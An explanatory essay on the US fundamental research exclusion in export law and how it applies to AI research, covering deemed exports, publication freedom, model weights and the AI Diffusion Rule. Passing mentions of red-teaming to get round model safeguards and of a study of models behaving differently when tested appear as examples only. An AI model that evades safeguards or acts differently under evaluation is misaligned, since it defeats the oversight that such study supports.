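# The Fundamental Research Exclusion in Export Law and Its Fit for AI Alignment and Capabilities Research

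## Why can sharing knowledge be an export, and why is open research exempt?

Export controls are laws that require people to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, they cover machine tools and night-vision equipment, as well as the knowledge of how to make such things. The main exception is openly published research. Under the fundamental research exclusion, US export controls do not apply to technology or software that arises from research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exclusion grew out of a Cold War dispute about Soviet access to American science, and it now determines how much artificial intelligence (AI) research the controls can cover.

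Two sets of regulations matter here. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civil and military uses and many purely civilian ones. The State Department runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other military items and the technical data that go with them. BIS's *General Information*, the opening part of the EAR, lists the EAR's purposes as national security, foreign policy, stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and sometimes keeping scarce goods in the country.

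An item is "subject to the EAR" when it falls within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and almost everything in the United States does. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes clear that this alone does not mean a licence is needed. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each entry with its own Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), but many items are not on the list. BIS says that only a relatively small percentage of exports require a licence application. Research that qualifies for the exclusion is outside BIS's jurisdiction, so it needs no licence under the EAR.

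### How a conversation can be an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person already inside the country. "Technology" roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. A release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology or code, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. So an email to a colleague in Berlin, a laboratory tour or a look at a private code repository can be an export. Boston College's *Key Definitions* adds video sessions and downloads from the cloud.

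A release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. Suppose a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa joins a university laboratory, and her supervisor shows her unpublished plans for a controlled infrared camera (the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* uses the same technology as its example). The supervisor has legally exported the technology to China, even though the plans never left the laboratory. If the technology needs a licence for China, the supervisor needed one before showing her the plans. There would be no export if the student held a green card, because the rule exempts permanent residents, US citizens and people with protected status, such as refugees.

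Nationality matters a great deal under these rules, and the EAR and the ITAR determine it differently. According to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016), the EAR go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR consider all current citizenships and the country of birth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists universities among the typical users of deemed-export licences. The usual justification for controlling deemed exports, which the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* repeats, is that working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information.

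### The dispute over Soviet access to American science

Knowledge became central to export policy in the 1970s. In 1976 a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that the government should worry less about finished products and more about design and manufacturing know-how. A country that learns to make a machine can build more without further shipments. The Defense Department adopted the idea as policy in 1977, and Congress wrote it into the export statute in 1979.

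On paper, this hardly affected universities. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reported that the State Department processed 35,800 ITAR licence applications in fiscal year 1981, and that officials estimated at most five to ten a year were university-related. The EAR of the time already had a general permission for published data, most teaching, and "scientific data", meaning information without a direct and significant connection to industrial processes.

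A series of government interventions in meetings and visits alarmed scientists, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*. In February 1980 the government told the American Vacuum Society that it would need an export licence to admit Communist-bloc scientists to a conference on bubble memory, a form of magnetic data storage. The same month the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists who had planned to attend a meeting on fusion research. That December the director of a Pentagon programme on very fast integrated circuits raised the possibility of using the EAR and ITAR to restrict the release of unclassified research data, and suggested that only citizens and immigrants be given access.

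The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California wrote in protest that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify the whole programme, which would defeat its own purpose because "the science underlying high technologies cannot be put back into the bottle". A year later the State Department wanted to confine a visiting Soviet roboticist, N. V. Umnov, to theoretical work, and Stanford replied that it could not host him on those terms. The largest intervention came in August 1982 at an optical engineering symposium in San Diego, when the Defense Department gave less than ten days' notice that it was blocking the presentation of many papers because foreign nationals would attend. The symposium lost over 150 of its 626 papers.

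The officials had reasons for concern too. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that the Soviets used scientific exchanges in a centrally directed effort to gather military technology and gave little back. Lawrence Brady of the Commerce Department likened the Soviet intelligence network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner". The National Academies described a structural problem: commercial money now paid for much of the research with both civil and military uses, so the government had lost its monopoly on new knowledge in some of these fields. Classification and contract terms might therefore no longer be enough to stop leaks.

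### The Corson report

In 1982 the National Academies set up a 19-member panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to study these issues. The Defense Department helped sponsor it, and its members included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former under secretary of defense. The panel's charge listed artificial intelligence, along with cryptology and fast integrated circuits, as a field it might examine.

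The panel agreed that a great deal of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it relevant to weapons. But it found a strong consensus that very little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication. Outsiders cannot fully check that finding, since it rests partly on secret briefings. The finding also covered only the Soviet Union and the near term, and the panel expected some university scientists to move closer to military applications. The panel worried most about the know-how that visitors pick up through long participation in a project, which journal articles don't convey.

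The panel weighed the leakage against the harms of control, which included slower research, weaker training of engineers, and damage to the American military's own supply of ideas. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning that a country stays ahead by discovering things faster than others can copy them. This argument concerns the net effect of openness across a whole research system, so some individual findings could still do more harm than good once published.

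The panel recommended no restriction of any kind on university research, basic or applied, unless the research involved a technology that met all four of its criteria. The technology had to be developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application. It had to have identifiable direct military uses, or else be dual-use and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States had to be the only source, or share the technology only with friendly countries whose controls were as secure as its own.

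Work that met all four criteria but still did not warrant classification fell into a small "gray area". For this work, the panel would have let the government write mild restrictions into its funding agreements. An agency could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in a project, or it could ask to see a manuscript when it went to the publisher. The agency would then have up to 60 days to seek changes but could not order them. The panel did not want the government to use the EAR or ITAR for gray areas in government-funded university research.

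### The 1985 directive

President Reagan's administration largely settled the matter on 21 September 1985, when it issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly" among scientists. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

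Two rules follow. The first is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The second is that when national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research, the means of control is classification. Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its awards periodically after that. If the government has not classified such research, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

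That last clause matters because a presidential directive binds the executive branch but cannot repeal acts of Congress, including the laws behind the EAR and ITAR. Physicists still welcomed the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in the magazine *Physics Today*, called it a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more cautious and found a loophole in the directive and the cover memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers.

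The directive is also simpler than the advice that came before it. It drops the four criteria and the gray area with its 60-day reviews. Federally funded research is either open or classified, though the statutes still apply. This helps universities, which can tell in advance how their work will be treated. But the directive also replaces questions about what a technology would do for an adversary with a test of whether scientists ordinarily publish this sort of work.

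The second rule has a gap that matters for AI because it covers only federally funded research. Classification is also limited. Under the executive order in force when the Corson panel reported, the government could classify only information that it owned, controlled or produced, or that others had produced for it. A company that pays for its own research is largely beyond that power, and private companies pay for most of the research on the strongest AI models. For such a company, export law and the other statutes in the proviso matter more than classification, the directive's preferred tool.

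Later administrations have kept NSDD-189 in place. Seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, answered an inquiry about export controls on research from Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense. She wrote in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* (Rice, 2001) that the policy "shall remain in effect", but only "in the interim", while the administration reviewed its controls. The letter is therefore a slightly weaker reaffirmation than people often take it to be. Senior Pentagon officials reaffirmed the directive in 2008 and 2010, and Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) described it in March as still current, though under pressure. Both the EAR and the ITAR now contain their own provisions for fundamental research, and it is these regulations, more than the directive,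 that a researcher has to satisfy.

### AI research and two kinds of uplift

AI researchers tend to sort their work by its purpose. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. One example is a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems act as intended and to detect when they do not.

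Arguments about publication often involve two kinds of safety work, interpretability and red-teaming. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model (a trained AI system) and how this produces its behaviour. Red-teaming means testing a model for failures and for ways round its safeguards, such as wording that gets it to answer a request it should refuse. People usually do both hoping to make models safer, but readers can use a published paper for other purposes.

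For that reason, it is more useful to ask what a disclosure helps other people do. Capability uplift is how much it helps others build or run more capable models, and misuse uplift is how much it helps someone do harm with an existing model. A disclosure can provide one without the other. A paper on cheaper training may offer a lot of capability uplift but nothing a criminal could use immediately. A red-teaming paper that includes a working way around a model's safeguards doesn't make any model more capable, but a reader could try the method right away.

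Apart from a few narrow exceptions, the exclusion depends on whether research is open, not on what it enables, so neither kind of uplift has much to do with whether it applies. Suppose a company's researchers develop a training method that would let competitors anywhere build much stronger models, and they are free to publish it and plan to post it online. If the method arose from fundamental research, it is outside the EAR. Suppose the same laboratory also finds a technique for detecting when a model is lying, which would be of little use to anyone with bad intentions, and the company decides to keep it private. That technique is subject to the EAR if it counts as technology at all, though sharing it may not require a licence.

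## What does the exclusion cover, and how is it lost?

Section 734.8 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which BIS reproduces in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, sets two conditions for the exclusion. The project has to be fundamental research, and the particular finding has to be "intended to be published", which depends mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish it. The second condition causes most of the trouble because it can stop being true halfway through a project.

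### What counts as fundamental research

BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, provided the researchers have not agreed to limits meant to protect business secrets or national security. BIS introduced this wording in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), where it explained that it had dropped NSDD-189's references to "basic" and "applied" research because they added words without changing the outcome of any analysis. So it doesn't matter how theoretical the work is. The exclusion can cover an engineering project with obvious commercial uses, but not pure mathematics done under a secrecy agreement.

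The exclusion covers what "arises during" the research as well as what results from it, so it extends to methods and interim findings. A BIS question-and-answer document with the same title as the rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), gives an example. A British and an American university study how the Marburg virus spreads and are free to publish their results and anything they received. The two teams can discuss methods and results without a licence, and foreign members of the American laboratory can take part, but sending samples of the virus to Britain requires a licence.

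BIS's first draft covered "technology" but not software. Thirty-two commenters objected, arguing among other things that researchers may write their findings in computer language, and BIS added software throughout. Two commenters also asked BIS to exempt physical products of research. BIS refused, saying that the policy behind the exclusion applies only to technology and software.

In principle, BIS identifies fundamental research by the intent and freedom to publish, not by the kind of institution. It says that people do such research in industry and federal laboratories as well as in universities. BIS does presume that work at an accredited American university is fundamental research unless the facts show otherwise.

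### Freedom to publish

Under section 734.8(b), a finding counts as "intended to be published" to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. The rule sets no deadline for publication. The draft rule required freedom to publish without restriction "or delay", but BIS removed those two words after a commenter pointed out that papers are often delayed for reasons unrelated to their sensitivity.

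The University of South Florida's *Fundamental Research* goes a little further and tells staff that the EAR exclude such results whether or not anyone publishes them. BIS's own answers describe a researcher who is free to publish and intends to. Someone who has a finished result but no firm plans to publish it is probably safe under either reading, but someone who has decided never to release it is not.

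Sponsors often want to review a manuscript before publication. BIS accepts some of these reviews, depending on what the reviewer can do with the results.

| What the researchers have agreed to | Effect on their results under the EAR |
|---|---|
| The sponsor checks for patent problems, with only a temporary delay | They stay outside the EAR |
| The sponsor checks that the paper does not reveal confidential information it supplied | They stay outside the EAR |
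| A federal laboratory reviews its own scientists' papers under its usual system | They stay outside the EAR |
| The sponsor may keep the new results as trade secrets | They are subject to the EAR until the restriction ends |
| The government may review papers and forbid publication | They stay outside if the researchers comply, except for anything the government withholds |
| The contract contains a general reminder of export law | None |

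BIS says that research stops being fundamental if the sponsor reviews the results partly to decide whether to keep them proprietary, even if the sponsor could keep them that way only with the researcher's voluntary cooperation.

This often affects company laboratories. BIS gives the example of a scientist in a corporation's central laboratory who works on high-powered lasers and wants to compare results with a visiting colleague from Vietnam. If the company reviews papers to decide what to withhold, the results are subject to the EAR and she may need a licence for the conversation. Once the company has cleared the results and she intends to publish them, she can discuss them freely, even before a paper appears. A finding's legal status can therefore change when a company's publication committee clears it.

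Researchers can lose the exclusion through a side agreement as well as the main contract, because the definition depends on what restrictions they have accepted, whichever document contains them. A professor who signs a confidentiality agreement with a company may give up the exclusion for results that the university's own contract left her free to publish. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* asks researchers to contact the university's research security office before they agree to nondisclosure terms, sponsor approval of publications, or limits on the citizenship of participants. Not all such terms end the exclusion.

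BIS treats restrictions in government contracts more leniently. Suppose a contract gives the Defense Department ninety days to review each paper and requires its approval before any foreign national joins the project. BIS says the researchers need not worry about the EAR as long as they follow those terms. If they export results in violation of the terms, the exclusion no longer covers that export, and they could face criminal penalties under the EAR as well as consequences under the contract.

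One commenter on the 2016 rule argued that the government may restrict research it funds only by classifying it, much as NSDD-189 provides. BIS called this "incorrect" and said it could control unclassified technology too. BIS's position is compatible with the directive on paper, because research that fails the test in section 734.8 isn't fundamental research under the EAR. But in practice, the government can write restrictions into the contract instead of choosing between leaving the research open and classifying it, as the directive requires.

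### How a finding loses its exemption

Under Note 2 to paragraph (a) of the regulation, a result becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, gave an example in a March 2023 speech to university security staff, which BIS published as *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*. In his example, everyone on a project plans to publish, but then someone notices a commercial use and the team decides to protect the technology. From then on, Axelrod said, the technology "may require a BIS license".

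The motive for withholding makes no difference. BIS treats a scientist who leaves something out of a paper "because of security concerns" the same way. Only the omitted material becomes subject to the EAR. The change is not retroactive, so earlier emails sharing that material with foreign colleagues remain lawful, but later ones may need a licence.

A group studying a dangerous bacterium might leave one laboratory step out of its paper because the step could help someone make a weapon. If the group had published the step, anyone in the world could have read it and no export licence would have been necessary. Oddly, because the group withheld it, answering a foreign colleague's question about it could count as an export.

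There is still a reasonable case for the rule. A licence requirement can only keep information from people who do not already have it, and BIS makes a similar point about patents, saying that controls on access to them would be impossible. The rule may also place little burden on cautious researchers. Technology that is subject to the EAR but not on BIS's control list falls into a residual category, EAR99, which people can usually export without a licence unless BIS restricts the destination, the recipient or the use.

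Under Note 1 to paragraph (b), results that researchers agreed to restrict qualify for the exclusion once all the restrictions have expired or the parties have removed them.

### Information that researchers receive

The exclusion covers a project's results, but much less of its inputs. Under Note 1 to paragraph (a), it does not apply to technology or software already subject to the EAR when someone releases it to researchers for their work. BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* describes a company that sends proprietary technology to a university on condition that nobody publishes it. Showing that technology to a foreign member of the laboratory may require a licence, even if the university's own results would be exempt.

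Whether the EAR apply when a company shares information with a university depends on the terms of the transfer. BIS gives the example of a company that wants to share confidential information with a university group that includes a Chinese researcher. If the agreement lets the university publish the information freely, the EAR do not apply to the transfer. If the two sides have agreed to a ban on publication, the company must first work out whether it needs a licence.

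When BIS proposed an earlier version of this note, six commenters complained that it arbitrarily narrowed the research NSDD-189 was meant to protect. BIS simplified the wording but kept the principle. Without that principle, a company could send controlled information anywhere by attaching it to an open research project.

### The separate rule for published information

Section 734.7 exempts unclassified technology and software, whatever the source, that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Open libraries, subscriptions that anyone can buy, public websites and open conferences count. So does sending a manuscript to a journal, a conference organiser or a co-author, intending it to become public if accepted. Copyright does not count as a restriction.

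The exclusions for published information and fundamental research overlap, but a researcher may need one when the other doesn't apply. In an example from BIS, a doctoral thesis on a controlled technology counts as published if it is readily available in the university library. If it is kept in a departmental office, it isn't published, and the author can send a copy abroad without regard to the EAR only if the work was fundamental research.

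A conference can be "open" even if the organisers select participants by scientific competence and charge a fee that reasonably reflects their costs, but not if they forbid all note-taking.

Section 734.7 applies whether or not the information came from research, so a company can generally take its own unclassified manufacturing process out of the EAR by posting it on a public website. During the 2016 revision, one commenter called this a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the rule didn't specify how long the material had to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS confirmed the rule but noted that other laws deal with people who post information they don't own.

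There are two exceptions, and both depend on what the published material is:

- Published encryption software under ECCN 5D002 remains subject to the EAR. The exception does not catch publicly available object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, if the matching source code meets separate conditions in the EAR.
- Files for making a firearm, or the frame or receiver that holds its working parts, remain subject to the EAR if someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

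These exceptions are narrow and depend on the material's form as well as its subject. The firearms provision covers a file that a machine can use directly, so it would not cover an ordinary article about how gunsmiths make receivers. In 2016 BIS also retained notes under which a printed book of encryption source code was not subject to the EAR, while the same code in electronic form was.

Section 734.8 does not repeat either exception, but university compliance offices often add their own. Oklahoma State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells researchers that the exclusion does not apply to encryption software or to software "created to detect or bypass security". Section 734.8 has no wording that corresponds to the last item. The university also requires the research to take place in the United States, which the section does not. A researcher's employer may well have stricter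 rules than the law.

### The ITAR version

The State Department's rules for military information, the ITAR, have a narrower exemption. They treat fundamental research as one kind of "public domain" information, and it qualifies only if it takes place "at accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." (ITAR text reproduced in CustomsMobile, *§ 120.34 Public domain*). A company or an independent non-profit institute can't use this provision, even if it works openly.

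Such organisations can still rely on other parts of the definition, including patents, public libraries, subscriptions and open conferences in the United States. But the general provision for "public release" applies only after the responsible government agency has approved it. Under the EAR, a public web page is enough, and an open conference can be in any country.

Even universities face some doubt about what the ITAR exclusion covers. The University of South Florida points out that the ITAR definition begins with information that "is published", so unpublished results may not qualify until an agency approves their release. The university also warns that the exclusion does not protect information provided as part of a "defense service", which broadly means helping foreign persons with military items.

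This matters only if the information concerns something covered by the ITAR, such as a missile or a military sensor. The EAR apply to civilian and most dual-use work, and under them a non-profit institute has the same exclusion as a university, though, unlike a university, it has no presumption in its favour.

### What stays outside the exclusion

The exclusion never covers physical goods. Axelrod described an Ivy League university that sent animal pathogens to research institutions in Canada, Belgium, France and elsewhere without the necessary licences. Staff noticed the mistake only during a later training session. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024), universities reported at least nine possibly illegal exports to organisations on BIS's Entity List over ten years, some involving genetic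 material.

A less obvious gap concerns services. Most of the EAR control items, but one section controls what "US persons" do. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Under eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, they need a licence to "support" certain activities:

- work on nuclear explosives or missiles in specified countries;
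- work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere;
- work on plants that make certain chemical-weapons ingredients, in many countries;
- military-intelligence uses or users in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a further group of heavily restricted countries.

"Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these activities. It also includes shipping items that are not subject to the EAR. An American consultant who helps a Chinese military-intelligence agency could therefore need a licence even if all the advice comes from published papers. BIS reviews applications for such licences with a presumption of denial.

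The same section also restricts helping to make advanced chips in China and some other countries. BIS expressly excludes information that qualifies as published or as fundamental research from these restrictions, but makes no such exception to those on weapons and military intelligence. Read very literally, "support" might even cover a scientist whose job is to write open papers that she knows a foreign weapons programme will read. The examples in the definition, such as financing, transporting and servicing, suggest something closer to working for or with the programme, but the text leaves this unclear.

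In 2024, BIS proposed extending these restrictions to support for foreign military users and the production of military items (*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*). The version of section 744.6 in force in August 2026 does not include that extension.

### Working with institutions on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and other parties that need extra licences to receive some or all items subject to the EAR. Fundamental research is not subject to the EAR, so the list does not restrict it. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) confirms that an American company can collaborate with a listed university if the work "remains limited to fundamental research".

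BIS said little more than that in an earlier version of its answer. In the current version, it also warns that a project's input data may be subject to the EAR even if its results aren't, and that research is not fundamental if someone restricts publication of its methods. A joint project that publishes its conclusions but keeps its techniques private could therefore need a licence.

BIS treats employees of a listed university like the university itself, so showing one of them controlled source code may require a licence even in the United States. The university's restrictions do not automatically apply to its students, but BIS regards their enrolment as a reason for extra checks.

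BIS may see risk in a conversation that is exempt from licensing. It tells a professor who wants to discuss unpublished work with a visiting Chinese scientist that she probably needs no licence if the work is fundamental research. It adds that she should probably assume someone will debrief the visitor about anything of military value.

### A decision procedure

Axelrod warned professors against the "misconception" that any research they mean to publish is "wholly exempt from export controls". He mentioned government restrictions and changes of plan, and recommended a fresh assessment at every stage of a project. A researcher can go through these steps each time, taking one item or piece of information at a time:

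1. Is it a physical object? If so, the exclusion does not apply. Go to step 7.
2. Does another agency control it? Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) has researchers check the ITAR for military items and the Energy Department's rules for nuclear technology. If either set of rules applies, follow it instead.
3. Is it already public, or will this step make it public? If so, it is outside the EAR unless it falls under the encryption or firearms exception. Go to step 8.
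4. Did someone else supply it on condition that it stay confidential? If so, treat it as a controlled input and go to step 7.
5. Did it come from research whose results people in the field ordinarily publish, and are the researchers free to publish it? Check every contract and side agreement. If a sponsor can still withhold the results, go to step 7.
6. Has anyone decided to keep this particular finding back? If so, go to step 7. If not, and the researchers intend to publish it, it is outside the EAR. Go to step 8.
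7. The item is probably subject to the EAR. Find its ECCN, then check the destination, the recipient and the intended use to see whether it needs a licence.
8. Even if the item needs no licence, check whether the work would support weapons or military intelligence under section 744.6. If it might, ask the export control office or BIS before going ahead.

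## Which parts of an AI research project does it cover?

An AI research project uses and produces many things, and researchers have to classify each one separately. Suppose an American university and an AI company want to study what happens inside a language model when it detects that it is being tested. The company lends the university an unreleased model. The team is free to publish its findings, although the company may check the paper for confidential information it supplied. One member is a doctoral student from China on a student visa, so showing her any technology subject to the EAR counts as an export to China.

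For each item, the team has to ask whether it is subject to the EAR, whether an ECCN covers it, and whether anyone needs a licence to share it with the student. These are the likely answers as of December 2026:

| Item | Subject to the EAR? | Covered by an ECCN? | Licence needed for the student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft paper | No | Does not arise | No |
| Training code that the team will release | No | Does not arise | No |
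| Small analysis model that the team will release | No | Does not arise | No |
| The company's unreleased model | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Test set held back for safety | Yes | Depends on its contents | Usually not, unless it contains weapons-related technology |
| Rented chips in the United States | Yes | Yes | Not for using them remotely |
| Weapons-related answers from the model | Often, unless the ITAR apply instead | Possibly | Possibly, from BIS or the State Department |

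### The paper, the code and the analysis model

Every draft of the paper, even the first, is outside the EAR because it reports fundamental research that the team is free to publish. The student can email a half-written draft to a former professor in Beijing.

The exclusion covers training code that the team writes for the project and plans to release, just as it covers the paper, but not code that the company supplies in confidence. If both kinds are in one repository, it is hard to tell which files the team may share freely.

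Researchers who study a model's internals often train a second, much smaller network that breaks the large model's activity into pieces people can recognise, such as a concept or a grammatical role. The smaller network consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, classified weights as technology. The fundamental research exclusion covers technology, so it should cover the smaller network's weights if the team is free to release them.

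WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* points out that whether an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) counts as "published" depends on its licence. If the team gave the weights only to approved applicants who promised not to pass them on, the weights would not legally count as published.

### The unreleased model, and why it usually needs no licence

The company's own model is subject to the EAR. The company has kept the model's weights secret and lent them under a confidentiality agreement, so they are an input to the research and not a result of it. But BIS's control list currently has no entry for AI model weights in general, so these weights fall into the residual category, EAR99. The company can normally let the student examine them without a licence.

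Most AI methods are in the same position, because the list mainly describes particular goods and the related software and technology. It has no general entry for training methods or interpretability techniques. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) described the controls on AI software as narrow and aimed only at niche, closed-weight systems. BIS has since removed one of those controls, the entry for model weights.

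For now, losing the exclusion often makes little practical difference to an AI researcher. An unpublished training method that would help a competitor build a much stronger model is subject to the EAR, but its owner can usually send it to a colleague in Germany, or even China, without a licence. The exclusion would matter much more if BIS added AI methods to its list.

There are several exceptions, and Cremean stresses that American items without a specific ECCN are still subject to controls on who receives them and what for:

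- **Destination.** A few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea, are off limits for almost everything without US permission.
- **Recipient.** Many parties on the Entity List need a licence even for EAR99 items, which could matter if the student still worked for a listed Chinese university.
- **End use.** A licence may be necessary if the exporter knows that the method will help with weapons of mass destruction, missiles or certain military-intelligence work.
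- **Subject matter.** An AI method may fall under the entry for something else. Unpublished software for designing controlled chips is an example.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a named item by writing to a single company. It did this for two Anthropic models in June 2026, then lifted the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

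### The control on model weights that BIS never enforced

For almost two years, the list had an entry for model weights. BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models (those whose weights the developer had not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for many transfers to 18 close partners such as Japan and Britain. For other destinations, BIS would have refused licences by default.

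The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control model weights because producing them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, yet a thief can easily copy them with ordinary computers. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. Other parts of a model, such as its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), are often public or can be reconstructed. BIS put no new restrictions on people who only use a model through an app or an API, a programming interface that returns a model's answers without providing its weights.

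Developers commonly estimate the operations needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. The 6 is an approximation: for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

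6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a sixteenth of the threshold. A developer using the same amount of text would have needed a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach it. The rule also counted the operations from any later training, such as fine-tuning the model for a particular task.

BIS called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and offered to consider better measures. It also recognised that unpublished improvements in algorithms were letting some developers train more capable models with the same computing power. Such improvements weaken the threshold. If someone published a training method that needed half as many operations, the method would be exempt, and developers everywhere could use it to build equally capable models further below the threshold.

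If BIS had enforced the entry, showing the weights to the student in the example might have required a licence. The rule waived the licence requirement for showing weights to foreign employees of companies and other organisations based in the United States or the partner countries. According to WilmerHale's summary, the waiver covers only "permanent regular employees", and a doctoral student may not be one.

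### Why BIS left published weights alone

ECCN 4E091 did not apply to weights that a developer had published, however powerful the model. BIS gave several reasons. It knew of no open-weight model that had passed 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought open weights did a lot of good by letting independent groups study safety and build defences, governments examine the risks for themselves, and small companies develop products, such as translation tools, for which the leading laboratories lacked the expertise.

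BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching for new dangers. Its judgement therefore depended on how capable open models were in early 2025 and might not hold for more capable ones.

Published weights would probably have been outside the EAR anyway, under the general rule for published information. Still, BIS could have written an exception for them, as it has for encryption software, and it decided not to. It also extended the exemption to some privately modified versions. According to BIS's explanation of the rule, a company could take published weights, train them further and keep the result secret without bringing it under 4E091. The extra training could be up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the original training, whichever was higher. (WilmerHale's summary gives lower limits, of 10^25 operations or 10%.)

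Under a further provision, BIS would not control a closed model that was less capable than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have much reason to steal it. Each stronger open-weight release could therefore free closed models from the licence requirement, both the developer's own and its competitors'.

### From rescission to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). None of these objections concerned open weights. BIS kept its focus on hardware, and the documents it issued alongside the announcement included a policy statement on chips used to train AI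 models (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025).

However, a press release cannot repeal a regulation, so ECCN 4E091 remained law. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule "remains legally in effect". Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule. During this period, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that officials had been ordered to ignore.

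The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed ECCN 4E091. The new rule is in force, although BIS is taking comments on it until January 2027.

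### The test set

The team in the example has written 500 questions to find out when the model behaves differently under testing. It decides not to publish 200 of them, because future models might learn the answers from the internet and because a few questions touch on dangerous subjects. Those 200 questions become subject to the EAR at that point.

Most test questions, such as one designed to catch a model lying, are not on the control list, so the student can keep working with them and the team can send them to a laboratory in London without a licence. But a set that includes unpublished details of how to produce a dangerous virus may need a licence, because BIS controls the technology for making certain pathogens and toxins. The team should therefore check each question rather than classify the file as a whole.

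### Rented chips

The chips that run large models have their own ECCNs, 3A090 and 4A090, and shipping the chips to China requires a licence even if the buyer intends to publish research. But the university in the example only rents time on chips in an American data centre, so it isn't exporting anything.

BIS has treated remote computing this way since an advisory opinion of January 2009, which it reaffirmed in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS has also said that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. A foreign colleague who only chats with the company's model therefore doesn't receive its weights. Someone who studies its internals usually needs much closer access, and the team would have to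 check what that access reveals.

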